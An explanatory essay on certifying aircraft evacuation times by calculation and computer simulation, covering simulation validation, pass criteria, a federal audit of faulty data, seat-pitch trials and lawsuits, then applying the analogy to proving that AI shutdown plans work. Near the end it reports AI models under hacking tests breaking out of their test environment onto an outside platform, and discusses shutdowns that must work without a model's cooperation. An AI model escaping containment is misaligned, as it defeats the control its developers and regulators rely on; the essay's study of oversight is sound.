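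The researchers also chose demonstrations that suited the model. They rejected those in which the exits finished at very different times, attendants' redirection of passengers had a major effect, or passengers refused to leave. The simulations assigned passengers to exits in a nearly ideal way and did not represent attendants redirecting them. The comparison therefore supports using the model for well-run evacuations, but provides little evidence of its accuracy when the crew is poorly coordinated, as in the failed MD-11 demonstrations.

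Repeating a simulation captures only the variation that the user builds into it. For the first narrow-body aircraft, one slow, badly placed passenger made the predicted evacuation times unusually long, however many times the researchers repeated the run. They recommended trying several random seating arrangements.

### Predicting an untested aircraft

A simulation that uses door timings from a demonstration already includes part of the result it is meant to predict. It can show that the model reproduces a known evacuation, but a manufacturer with an untested aircraft has no such timings.

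Pooled timings make the test more realistic. However, the pool combined all the group's data from past demonstrations, so it probably included data from the six aircraft in the comparison. A stricter test would remove each aircraft's data from the pool before simulating that aircraft.

Even with this possible advantage, the model did badly on the second narrow-body aircraft. The demonstration took 9 seconds longer than the average prediction and longer than any of the 1,000 runs. Galea and colleagues thought the demonstration had been unusually slow for that type of aircraft, which is possible. But underestimating evacuation time is a more serious error than overestimating it, because it could lead a regulator to approve an aircraft that would fail.

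A blind prediction, made without knowing the result, is more convincing. The Fire Safety Engineering Group considered its successful blind prediction for a Boeing 767 a "compelling argument" for using models, at least for derivative aircraft. The group's *Prediction of Certification Trials* reports another close match, with simulated times of 69.5 to 74.4 seconds and an observed time of about 70.3. These few successes are encouraging, but they all involve familiar equipment. The group would require component tests to supply the missing data for a new type of exit, or for a known type higher above the ground than before.

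*Computer model for numerical simulation of emergency evacuation of transport aeroplanes* (2016) describes an agent-based model that its developers tuned and verified with data from narrow-body demonstrations. They faced the same difficulty, because few demonstrations are available and any used for tuning can no longer serve as an independent test.

### Defining a pass over many runs

When a simulation gives a thousand evacuation times, the regulator has to decide how many may exceed 90 seconds. *The use of computer simulation for aircraft evacuation certification* (Galea, 2004) compared several possible rules.

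The 255-passenger aircraft in the table passed its demonstration, but 3 of the 1,000 simulated evacuations with pooled timings took longer than 90 seconds. The aircraft would pass if the 90-second limit applied to the average time or to 95 percent of the runs, but fail if it applied to every run.

Requiring every run to succeed would also make the outcome depend on how many runs the manufacturer performed. If each run has a 0.3 percent chance of exceeding the limit, the chance of having no failures is 74 percent over 100 runs but only 5 percent over 1,000.

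Galea also considered picking one simulated run at random and treating it as the demonstration. This would reproduce the current standard, including its main weakness, because an aircraft that fails in half of its runs would still have a 50% chance of passing. It would also discard most of the information that makes simulation useful. Another option was to simulate all the aircraft that had already passed and base the acceptable failure rate on the results.

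The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of the simulation runs finish. Galea suggested that aviation follow the example of shipping or the building industry, where engineers compare the time people need to escape a fire with the time they would have.

Under Galea's most cautious plan, manufacturers would at first continue to hold demonstrations and also simulate them. The aircraft would have to pass both tests, and regulators could check whether the measured times fell within the predicted ranges. One opponent of the FAA's 1995 draft had proposed a similar trial period for the calculation by exit. Once regulators trusted the models enough, they could drop the demonstration for aircraft with sufficient data. Later they could add exit combinations common in accidents, and eventually more realistic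 accident conditions.

### The 2025 study for the FAA

*Investigating the Expanded Use of Modelling and Simulation for Evacuation Certifications* (Galea, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), a later FAA-funded study by the Greenwich group, simulated a single-aisle aircraft similar to a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320, with 180 passengers and five crew. The aircraft had a pair of Type C doors at each end and two pairs of Type III exits over the wing. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times, each time with a different group of passengers who met the age and sex quotas.

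Half of the exits were open in every scenario. The table again gives the seconds until the last person left the cabin. The last row comes from an earlier study.

| Open exits | Exit people used | Median | 95th percentile | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each pair | Best for the whole cabin | 67.7 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| One from each pair | Nearest | 84.3 | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| Both front doors, two overwing exits | Best for the whole cabin | 88.6 | 94.7 | 102.7 |
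| Both front doors, two overwing exits | Nearest | 122.0 | 127.7 | 139.7 |

The first row represents a normal demonstration. Replacing the open rear door with a second front door added 23 seconds to the 95th percentile, although the number and types of exits stayed the same. People could not reach the front through the single aisle fast enough to keep both doors in constant use, and one slow passenger could hold up the flow to both.

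When passengers went to their nearest exit, too many of them used the small overwing exits, which added 19 seconds to the result in the first row. That difference is a rough measure of how much time the crew can save by directing passengers well. The median rose to about 135 seconds in the worst case, in which both front doors were open, passengers used their nearest exit, and a quarter of them tried to take their bags.

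The spread in the first row also suggests how much a demonstration's time would vary if the manufacturer repeated it. The figures imply a standard deviation of only about 2 seconds. Real demonstrations probably vary more, because the simulated crew performed equally well in every run.

The model may also underestimate evacuation times. The researchers used the demonstration of a similar aircraft with nine more people on board to estimate that this one would take 76.9 seconds. That is 9 seconds above the simulated median and only 0.1 seconds below the slowest of 1,000 runs, though the researchers called the simulation a reasonable approximation because the estimate lies within the simulated range. In the demonstration, evacuation finished at somewhat different times at different exits, which may explain part of the gap. If the model's times are 9 seconds too short, the aircraft would still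 pass under normal demonstration conditions, but more than half of the runs in the second row would exceed 90 seconds.

In the second row's scenario, 53 of the 1,000 runs took 90 seconds or more, so the aircraft narrowly fails the 95 percent rule. Chance alone could easily change that number by ten or more in another set of 1,000 runs. A regulator using this rule would need to require more runs when a result is this close to the limit.

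#### A weighted average

For ships, every scenario has to meet the limit. By that rule, this aircraft would fail three of the four scenarios, even though it resembles some of the most common airliners in service. Galea and colleagues thought the rule unsuitable for aircraft because some scenarios are less likely than others and the models may predict them less reliably. They proposed combining the results:

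T = W₁ × D + W₂ × S

D is the demonstration time, S is a weighted average of the 95th percentile times from the simulated scenarios, and W₁ and W₂ are weights that add up to 1. Both D and T would have to be below 90 seconds. Regulators would set the weights in advance and could give the simulations more weight as they gained confidence in them.

The choice of weights can decide the outcome. If all four scenarios in the table count equally, S is 96.0 seconds. The estimated demonstration time is 76.9 seconds. If the demonstration and the simulations have equal weight, T is 86.4 seconds and the aircraft passes, but if the demonstration counts for only a quarter, T rises to 91.2 seconds and the aircraft fails. Like the summed time margin, the average lets a good result offset a very bad one, in this case a scenario that takes more than two minutes.

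### Objections to certification by simulation

Every model needs data on how people behave, and such data are scarce even for demonstrations. In 2005 the Greenwich group had timings for unassertive attendants from only three Type A exits and no Type C exits. The Type C data were still missing in 2025, so the new study could test only a slight loss of assertiveness, which added about a second. It could not show the effect of a very passive crew.

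Manufacturers own much of the data. According to FlightGlobal's *Efforts to replace live evacuation trials with computer modelling are being hampered*, sources at Embraer said the company had wanted to use more modeling to certify its 190 regional jet but could not get enough data from other manufacturers' demonstrations.

Another objection is that the models depend on tests that leave out the smoke, fire and trauma of a real emergency. Galea himself contrasted a British certification trial, in which everyone left a Boeing 737 in 75 seconds, with the 1985 Manchester fire, in which the last survivor got out after five and a half minutes. The objection is serious when regulators want to simulate accidents, but matters less if a simulation only has to predict a demonstration, which leaves out the same things. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which supports considering models as an alternative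 to live tests, wrote that regulators would need evidence that the model is accurate for each factor it covers.

A manufacturer that runs its own model would also have many opportunities to make optimistic choices, such as assuming that everyone goes to the best exit. The 2025 study recommended that regulators specify the input data and require standard checks of the software. Manufacturers would also have to share their input and output files so that others could verify the results. Independent tests of the models would help too, since the developers of airEXODUS carried out both the 2005 and 2025 studies.

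Manufacturers may not be eager to use simulation. FlightGlobal reported that Galea, speaking at a cabin safety conference in Lisbon, said large manufacturers were reluctant to give up the single live test because a more detailed evaluation might reveal shortcomings, and would not accept the extra regulatory burden unless it became mandatory.

Paralyzed Veterans of America feared that airlines would use simulations to justify limiting the number of disabled passengers on a flight.

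### The regulators' position

In its 2012 circular, the FAA wrote that it had not yet found any program acceptable as a substitute for a demonstration. It did not rule out accepting one, but wanted its standards staff to review any application.

The available evidence suggests that neither the FAA nor EASA has accepted a program since then, but this is uncertain. The FAA-funded study of April 2025 still described the use of simulated data as a proposal and left regulators to decide the scenarios, weights and pass criteria after consulting the industry and unions. EASA accepts the relevant parts of the FAA's circular as guidance, so it may well take a similar view. An approval for a single project could have gone unnoticed, because the manufacturers hold most records of evacuation analyses.

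Congress ordered a study of evacuation standards in 2024. The study is overdue, and US senators Duckworth and Baldwin (2026) complained about it in a letter to the FAA. It could give the agency a chance to reconsider.

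## Checking the data behind an analysis

The calculation by exit and the computer simulation both use data from earlier tests, so errors in those data carry over into the predicted evacuation time. Someone checking an analysis needs to know how old the data are, what the manufacturer left out, whether the figures match the original test, whether they fit today's passengers, and who may see them. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined all of these points for its 2020 audit and recalculated the exit times for the 29 models that the FAA had certified by analysis.

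### Age of the data

The FAA sets no limit on the age of the data. Results from a 1974 demonstration supported a 2018 approval, when they were then 44 years old. For the six common airliners certified by analysis, the oldest test behind each approval was between 8 and 28 years old.

Old data may still be valid, since a door of a given size is as wide now as it was in 1974. But slides and crew training have changed, and the FAA revised the test conditions in 1978, 1993 and 2004. An engineer who reuses the 1974 results has to work out whether each change would make people evacuate faster or slower.

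In one case, a manufacturer calculated an evacuation time from data about 12 years old, although it could have used data about 3 years old. With the older data, everyone assigned to one door got out in under 90 seconds. When the auditors used the newer data, that door did not meet the 90-second limit.

The auditors did not name the aircraft or publish the two times, so the gap may have been small. Suppose a door takes 10 seconds to prepare and 80 people use it. If they leave at average intervals of 1.00 second, the last person is out after 89 seconds. At 1.02 seconds, the last person is out after 90.6 seconds, and the door fails the 90-second limit. The newer test may not have been more accurate, since its crew may have been unusually slow. But the FAA wants an analysis to predict conservatively, and using only the faster of two results is not conservative. A reviewer can guard against this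 by asking for every test of the same exit and slide and repeating the calculation with each.

### Missing people and mismatched numbers

The auditors found that the FAA had certified ten models, about a third of those they checked, using inaccurate data or analyses that left out some participants' exit times.

In a 1996 demonstration, for example, the flight attendants swept the cabin for remaining passengers before leaving and still got out within 90 seconds. The manufacturer's report on the test called this a "non emergency cabin sweep" that crews should not perform in an unplanned evacuation. In analyses of two models in 1998 and 2011, the manufacturer left out the attendants' exit times because the sweep had lengthened the evacuation. This omission made the exits the attendants used appear faster than they had been.

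The manufacturer's reason has some merit, because the FAA lets manufacturers adjust for unusual events if they document the adjustment. But Appendix J requires the crew, as well as the passengers, to be on the ground within 90 seconds. A more careful adjustment would have subtracted only the time spent on the sweep and kept the time the attendants needed to reach the door and go down the slide. Crews probably do sometimes check the cabin in an unplanned evacuation, too. In the A380 demonstration, an attendant spent about ten seconds doing so.

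In another analysis, the counts of people using three of the four doors did not match the report on the original demonstration. The FAA certified the aircraft anyway, and the auditors could not tell whether it had noticed the discrepancy. Such a mistake can matter because the count is used to calculate the flow rate. If 70 people pass through a door in 70 seconds, the average interval is 1.01 seconds. If someone copies the number as 75, the interval falls to 0.95 seconds. For a new cabin with 80 people at that door and 10 seconds of preparation, the mistake cuts the calculated time from 90.1 seconds, which fails, to 84.7, which passes.

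The auditors did not report how many of the ten models would have failed with correct and complete data. Their finding is therefore stronger evidence of poor checking by the FAA than of unsafe aircraft. Someone with the original report and film can easily find both kinds of error by recounting the people at each door and asking for a list of everyone the analysis leaves out.

### Today's passengers

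The FAA last changed the age and sex mix for demonstrations in 1993, and last studied passengers' characteristics in 2004. Americans have grown heavier over the decades, and the auditors concluded that nobody knew whether the volunteers still resembled airline passengers.

They also criticized the lack of research on emotional support animals, which had become more common in cabins. United Airlines reported in 2018 that the number of passengers bringing one had risen 75 percent in a year. FAA officials said they lacked the approval needed to study animals in cabins.

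A mismatch between the data and today's passengers is harder to correct than a copying error. If people now leave their seats more slowly, the old film can't show the difference, and someone has to run new tests.

### Who keeps the records

FAA staff attend demonstrations, but the agency leaves most of the detailed results with the manufacturers. Officials explained that the manufacturers consider the information proprietary and that the FAA can obtain it on request.

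In its formal response, the FAA said it keeps selected data, including test plans, reports and analyses. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that the agency used these data to identify risks, or that the data were sufficient to check the manufacturers' work. Being able to request a file is a weak safeguard if nobody has reason to suspect an error. Without its own archive, the FAA also can't easily compare results across manufacturers. The auditors said the lack of validated data had also held back the agency's work on a computer model.

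The auditors recommended that the FAA regularly collect and analyze data on real evacuations. They also recommended that it keep a record of critical data from demonstrations and analyses, and use it to ensure that the data are accurate and up to date. The FAA agreed to both. It promised to have the record-keeping policy in place by March 31, 2021, and the data collection by December 31, 2021. The auditors classed both recommendations as "resolved but open", meaning they had accepted the FAA's plans and were waiting for it to act on them.

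It is unclear whether the FAA has finished either task. In 2026 it was still planning a survey to collect basic information about real evacuations, which suggests that at least the data collection was incomplete.

### The claim about 28-inch seats

In the dispute over seat spacing, the FAA relied on tests that outsiders couldn't see. FlyersRights, the passenger group that petitioned the FAA in 2015, reported that average seat pitch in economy class had shrunk from 35 inches to 31, and to 28 on some aircraft. The FAA rejected the petition in February 2016. It wrote that manufacturers had successfully tested evacuations at pitches of 28 and 29 inches, but it did not cite any of the tests.

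FlyersRights challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and partly won in July 2017. Judge Millett (2017), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, wrote that the studies the FAA had supplied did not address seat dimensions. One found that waist size, out of ten variables, had the largest effect on how fast people got through an exit. The tests at 28 and 29 inches were not in the record. The FAA called them proprietary, but it had not offered to file them under seal or with the confidential parts removed. Its lawyer did not know whether the tests had accounted for larger passengers.

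"We cannot affirm the sufficiency of what we cannot see," Millett wrote. The court told the FAA to reconsider the petition and support any new refusal with evidence. It did not order the agency to regulate seats, because the FAA claimed to have information that would justify its original refusal.

The court also rejected the argument that the limit on the number of seats protects passengers from cramped rows. An airline can stay within the limit by giving first class plenty of room and squeezing economy class.

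In July 2018 the FAA again refused to regulate seat size or legroom. Runway Girl Network reported that the agency's evidence included five videos, three from Airbus and one each from Boeing and Embraer, and a sworn statement by Jeff Gardlin, the FAA cabin safety specialist, who had witnessed full demonstrations of 18 aircraft models. A critic objected that none of the videos showed a complete evacuation. Fortune's *FAA Says It Won't Regulate Seat Size or Legroom* (2018) quotes an FAA official as writing that the agency had "no evidence" that even a larger passenger would need more than a couple of seconds to get up. FlyersRights complained in a press release, *Passenger Group Reacts to FAA Refusal to Regulate Airline Seats and Legroom*, that the FAA would not release the full tests to outside experts and did not keep its own copy of the detailed data.

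The videos could show that nobody got stuck in those particular rows, but not that seat pitch makes no difference, because that would require a comparison with roomier seats.

In the same response, the FAA stated that manufacturers had held full-scale demonstrations with every seat at a 28-inch pitch, citing the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A320 as examples. The DOT Office of Inspector General checked this against the 43 demonstration reports. Thirty mentioned seat pitch, and only one of those demonstrations had every seat at 28 inches. In the other 29, almost all the seats had a larger pitch, in some cases up to 38 inches. The 737-300 and the A320 were both among the 29, so both of the FAA's examples were wrong. The auditors attributed the error to the FAA's lack of comprehensive records. The FAA does not require manufacturers to report the pitch they use.

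The FAA also argued that seat pitch was unlikely to fall below 27 inches, because seat bottoms are typically about 18 inches from front to back and the rules on how far seats may bend in a crash require about 9 inches between one seat and the next. This reasoning gives a likely minimum pitch but does not show how quickly people could leave their seats.

### CAMI's seat trials

In October 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to set minimum dimensions for passenger seats. To inform the decision, CAMI ran trials in Oklahoma City from November 2019 to January 2020. *Effects of Airplane Cabin Interiors on Egress I* (Weed, Beben and colleagues, 2021) describes the trials. The researchers expected seat spacing to make little difference, because people spend longer waiting in the aisle and at the door than getting out of their row.

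The researchers recruited 775 people and measured their height, weight, waist and other dimensions. For safety, they excluded anyone under 18 or over 60, although four people over 60 were included by mistake. Each person tried a row of seats at a 28-inch pitch and another at 26 inches. The researchers judged that six people could not sit in the 28-inch row. Another 56 reported they could not sit in the 26-inch row.

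Of the 775 people, 718 then took part in evacuations of a narrow-body cabin simulator. They formed 12 groups of about 60, and each group evacuated four times through a door onto a ramp. United Airlines flight attendants directed them, and the first 70 percent out earned an extra $25 each time. Every group used seats 16 and 18 inches wide. Eight groups used seat pitches of 32 and 28 inches, and the other four used 32 and 34 inches. The table gives the average time for the first 54 people to get out.

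| Groups | Seat pitch (inches) | 18-inch-wide seats (s) | 16-inch-wide seats (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 32 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| 1–8 | 28 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
| 9–12 | 32 | 35.9 | 34.3 |
| 9–12 | 34 | 36.1 | 33.7 |

None of the differences between seat layouts was statistically significant. Weed and colleagues concluded that seats at the pitches now in service can accommodate 99 percent of the American population without slowing their evacuation.

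The trials make a large effect unlikely for people like these volunteers, but they can't rule out a moderate one. Averaged over both widths, the first eight groups took 1.1 seconds longer at 28 inches than at 32. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 second faster to about 3.5 seconds (9 percent) slower. In the Boeing 757 example, a 10 percent slower flow was enough to make one door fail.

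Practice also had a larger effect than seat pitch. The groups averaged 39.1 seconds on their first evacuation and 34.9 on their fourth. CAMI varied the order of the layouts to allow for this, but the improvement still made a small difference between layouts harder to detect.

Seat pitch is also an imprecise measure of space. At a 28-inch pitch, CAMI's thickly padded older seats left 25 inches between a seat's back and the seat in front. British rules required at least 26 inches until 2014. The researchers informally measured seats on aircraft in service and found 1 to 1.5 inches more space than in the test seats. In this respect, the trials were harder than an evacuation from modern seats at the same pitch.

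### The National Academies' review

CAMI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the study. Their report, *Peer Review of the Federal Aviation Administration's Study* (2025), found that the trials did not support the conclusion about 99 percent of the population.

The reviewers could not tell how CAMI had arrived at the figure. It may have come from the six volunteers, 0.8 percent of the total, who could not sit in the 28-inch row. But people who can sit in a seat may not be able to leave it quickly. The volunteers also included no children and almost nobody over 60, so they could not represent the whole population.

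CAMI kept five of the six people out of the evacuations, and the sixth took part only with wider spacing. Yet on the videos, all six appear to get into and out of the 28-inch row, though with difficulty, and three had flown within the past year. The National Academies pointed out that people who struggle to leave a seat are the ones needed to test whether such delays matter.

CAMI left out other results too. Two of the groups were short of people, so it timed only the first 54 people out in every group, which usually meant ignoring the last six. In a separate analysis of the intervals between people, it removed 34 unusually long intervals as outliers. It also removed the first person out in each trial. The reviewers thought those 48 times might show the effect of the seats most directly, because nobody was in the first person's way. Removing outliers is common practice, but CAMI did not explain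 what had caused these delays. As with the manufacturer that left out its flight attendants, most of the omitted results were for people who were slow or late to leave, who determine when an evacuation ends.

The volunteers were also young. Only 14 percent were over 50, while Appendix J requires at least 35 percent. They were slightly larger than the average American aged 18 to 60, so CAMI inferred that they would be slower. The reviewers doubted this because the volunteers' youth may have offset their size.

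The most important criticism was that CAMI had tested an average group of passengers. CAMI itself found that people with larger waists tended to take longer to leave, but it never varied the number of large people or where they sat. Some flights carry many more large passengers than others. If one traveler in ten exceeds a certain waist size, a flight with 180 passengers will have 18 such people on average, but roughly one flight in 20 will have 25 or more by chance alone. The National Academies suggested using national survey data to estimate a passenger mix so unfavorable that only 5 percent of flights would have one as bad or worse, and then testing a group like that.

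The reviewers did accept the age limits as a reasonable way to protect participants. They also thought the ramp did not undermine the comparison between seats. The aisle clears sooner with a ramp, so any delay in the rows should be easier to see.

They recommended restoring the missing results and using the videos to time how long people of different sizes take to leave their row. These timings could reveal a harmful effect of spacing, but they could not prove that spacing makes no difference. Proving that would take further trials, or a combination of small experiments and computer simulations, with body size as one of the variables.

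### The overdue rule on seat dimensions

Section 577 of the 2018 law gave the FAA one year to set minimums for seat pitch, width and length "that are necessary for the safety of passengers". The deadline passed in October 2019, before CAMI's trials had started. The FAA released the results on March 31, 2022, without giving a timetable for a rule, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA: Today's airline cabins do not impede evacuations*. That August, the FAA (2022) asked the public which dimensions might be necessary for safety. Members of Congress replied in the *Joint comment letter to FAA on seat size* (2022) that the 2018 law had sent "a clear signal".

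FlyersRights had already gone back to court in January 2022, asking for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an agency do what the law clearly requires. The court refused in March 2023. Judge Walker (2023), in *In re: Flyers Rights Education Fund*, interpreted the law as requiring minimum seat dimensions only if they are necessary for safety. FlyersRights had not shown a "clear and indisputable" link between small seats and slow evacuations, while the FAA had evidence from its own tests and a review of nearly 300 real evacuations.

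The court did not declare the seats safe, and Walker noted that new evidence might show that a rule was necessary. The outcomes in 2017 and 2023 differed in large part because the FAA had to support its refusal with evidence in 2017, while FlyersRights had to show in 2023 that its right to a rule was beyond dispute. The National Academies' review, published two years later, would have weakened the FAA's case, but it did not show that current seats are dangerous.

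FlyersRights had also filed a new petition in October 2022, asking for seats that would fit at least 90 percent of Americans. The FAA denied it in April 2023, saying that minimum dimensions were not currently necessary for safety. The group asked the agency to reconsider that July, according to its press release *FlyersRights.org Responds to FAA's Denial of Minimum Seat Size Standards* (2023). In 2025 the National Academies still described decisions on regulating seat width and pitch as pending, and the FAA does not appear to have issued a rule since.

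### Commercial secrecy and outside checking

Another FlyersRights lawsuit suggests how a Freedom of Information Act request for evacuation data would fare, although the case did not involve evacuation tests. The group had asked for the documents the FAA used in deciding whether to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. The FAA found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most of them under the law's exemption for confidential business information (D.C. Circuit, 2023). A lower court upheld this in 2021, and the appeals court agreed in June 2023.

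FlyersRights argued that the FAA and Boeing had promised transparency. The court found those promises too general to require either of them to release the documents, according to the legal news site FOIA Advisor. The court also let the FAA withhold some of its own comments because they would have revealed Boeing's information. *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA*, the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, adds that the court accepted evidence that more selective redaction would have left only meaningless fragments.

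A law review essay, *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, argues that a 2019 Supreme Court decision made it easier for companies to hide damaging information. Evacuation data are further protected because FOIA covers only records that an agency holds, and the FAA leaves many evacuation records with the manufacturers.

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to keep their test data secret. A demonstration is expensive, and its results can save the manufacturer from repeating it, even decades later. Companies might also record problems less candidly if competitors and critics could read every report. But secrecy can lead to more tests, and so more injuries, when one company can't use another's data. Embraer had this problem with its 190 jet.

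The stronger argument for outside checking is that the existing checks missed errors. The FAA could see any file it asked for and still certified ten aircraft models using inaccurate or incomplete data. Auditors from outside the agency found the mistakes by comparing the analyses with the original reports. They published their findings without naming the manufacturers in the examples of faulty data, so an independent review need not expose commercial secrets.

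CAMI released the time of every evacuation, along with the videos, as supporting data for *Effects of Airplane Cabin Interiors on Egress I*, so anyone can check its work for errors. For one evacuation on the tenth day, the tables list 38.22 seconds for the first 54 people and 37.35 seconds for all 60, which is impossible. The error affects only the comparison between 32-inch and 34-inch seat pitch. If a confidential analysis contained a similar error, nobody outside the FAA and the manufacturer could spot it.

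Manufacturers could allow such checks without publishing everything. For each exit, a public summary could give the test date, the number of people, the preparation time, the flow rate and any results left out. The FAA's own circular already includes door timings from the Boeing 757-200. The FAA requires applicants to make the sources of their data available, so a competitor without the original film or test report would gain little from the summary.

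## Whether AI shutdown plans could be certified without a live test

Federal and California lawmakers want the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to be able to shut them down in an emergency. If such a law passes, a regulator will have to decide what counts as proof that a shutdown plan works. A live test would interrupt services that people rely on, so developers will probably ask to prove it on paper. Aircraft evacuation is only a partial analogy, and neither the federal bill on shutdowns nor California's summary of its proposals mentions it.

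### Stopping the system and coping without it

A shutdown plan contains two separate claims. The stopping claim is that named AI systems will stop within a set time after an order. The continuity claim is that the services relying on those systems can continue without them.

The stopping claim has to cover every copy of the model, including any that the developer runs on its own servers, sells through cloud companies or uses internally. It also has to define "stopped", because developers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks using other software. An agent may finish a task it has already begun while the model accepts no new requests, and a program the agent started may keep running after the model is off. The measured time also depends on when the clock starts, as it does in real evacuations.

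Evacuation certification has no equivalent of the claim that services relying on a model can continue after it is shut down, because nobody needs the aircraft once it is empty. That claim can also conflict with the claim that the plan stops the model quickly. A hospital using the model has less time to switch to an alternative if the shutdown takes one minute than if it takes an hour. A regulator should therefore ask for separate evidence for each claim.

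### Shutdown requirements in 2025 and 2026

The California Legislature's 2024 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed a year later, covers safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a database entry summarizing the law, lists no duty to be able to shut a model down.

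In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom issued an order that revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released in November, would require companies to have "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the proposal as requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut models down. "Verified" and "demonstrate" could mean anything from a live test to a reviewed document. The recommendations are not law, and California's legislators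 could not introduce bills based on them until December 7.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, is the bill in Congress that deals most directly with shutdown. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. The company would then have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had complied, but the bill sets no limit in minutes or hours.

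The bill also does not require a test in advance. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection only after a company had confirmed that it had carried out an order, though it could still include tests in its rules. A company that discovered a technical defect in its shutdown system would have 30 days to correct it without violating the law. This is lenient, but it gives companies a reason to test their own systems, since they could fix a fault they found early without being fined.

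Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI as saying that "no law guarantees" that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The kill switch bill was still waiting for a vote in late November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. A developer can't write a testable claim that it can stop a model until lawmakers specify at least what the switch must shut off.

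Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, be able to halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The act also requires developers to test high-risk systems, but it doesn't prescribe a test of the stop button. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

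At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. That commitment does not ensure that they can stop a model already in use. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers hold regular exercises. No developer or government appears to have published the results of a full shutdown exercise.

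### The shutdown of June 12, 2026

The closest thing to a full-scale trial was unplanned. On June 9, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

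All times in the timeline below are converted to US Eastern time. The log entries come from outage records such as IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), which is a copy of Anthropic's status notice.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, afternoon | The White House calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to disable the models |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The written order arrives |
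| June 12, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| June 12, 10:03 pm | Anthropic reports errors on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| June 13, 4:25 am | The web-hosting company Netlify reports that its customers' requests to Fable 5 are failing |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores both models |

The Miami Herald, citing Axios, reported the 90-minute deadline. It also reported that the letter arrived hours after the call, so the deadline had probably passed before Anthropic had the order in writing. The status notice appeared three and a half hours after the letter, but Anthropic may have shut off the models before or after that. Anthropic has shown that it can cut off its customers within an evening, but it is unclear from the public record whether it can do so in 90 minutes.

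The shutdown also depended on other companies. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. A test confined to Anthropic's own servers would not have covered this step.

Evidence on whether services kept running is mixed. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the software company Cosmic claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically switched its customers to Opus 4.8 without downtime. But requests failed on Netlify. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify closed the incident two days later, although Fable 5 did not return until July. A "resolved" notice is therefore poor evidence that a service has recovered what it lost.

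The errors on Opus 4.8 began 73 minutes after the suspension notice, but it is unclear whether diverted users overloaded it. The log kept by IsDown (2026) doesn't list causes, and it contains nearly 50 other incidents over 30 days, including several on Opus 4.8 before the suspension. The shutdown was also an easy test of continuity, because the suspended models were only three days old and few services could have depended on them yet.

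### A different kind of emergency

Nobody reported that the models had done anything to prevent the June shutdown. The next month, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call reported that the test was internal and that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models. Blocking customers' access would not have stopped the models, because no customer was running them.

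The U.S. House of Representatives bill excludes events during structured testing, so such an incident might not let the government order a shutdown. But the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion might end when the agents escape. Under either reading, the stopping claim should cover systems under test as well as those on sale.

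### Safety cases

The nearest AI counterpart to certification by analysis is a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. British regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used safety cases for decades.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from outside controls is the most useful for showing that a system can be stopped. If the shutdown works without the model's cooperation, the developer doesn't have to predict how the model will behave.

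An evacuation analysis is easier to check than a safety case because anyone with the figures can repeat the calculation. A safety case may combine measurements with expert judgment, and its conclusion may not be a single number. The FAA missed errors even in evacuation analyses, so a safety case, being longer and less numerical, would need at least as much outside checking.

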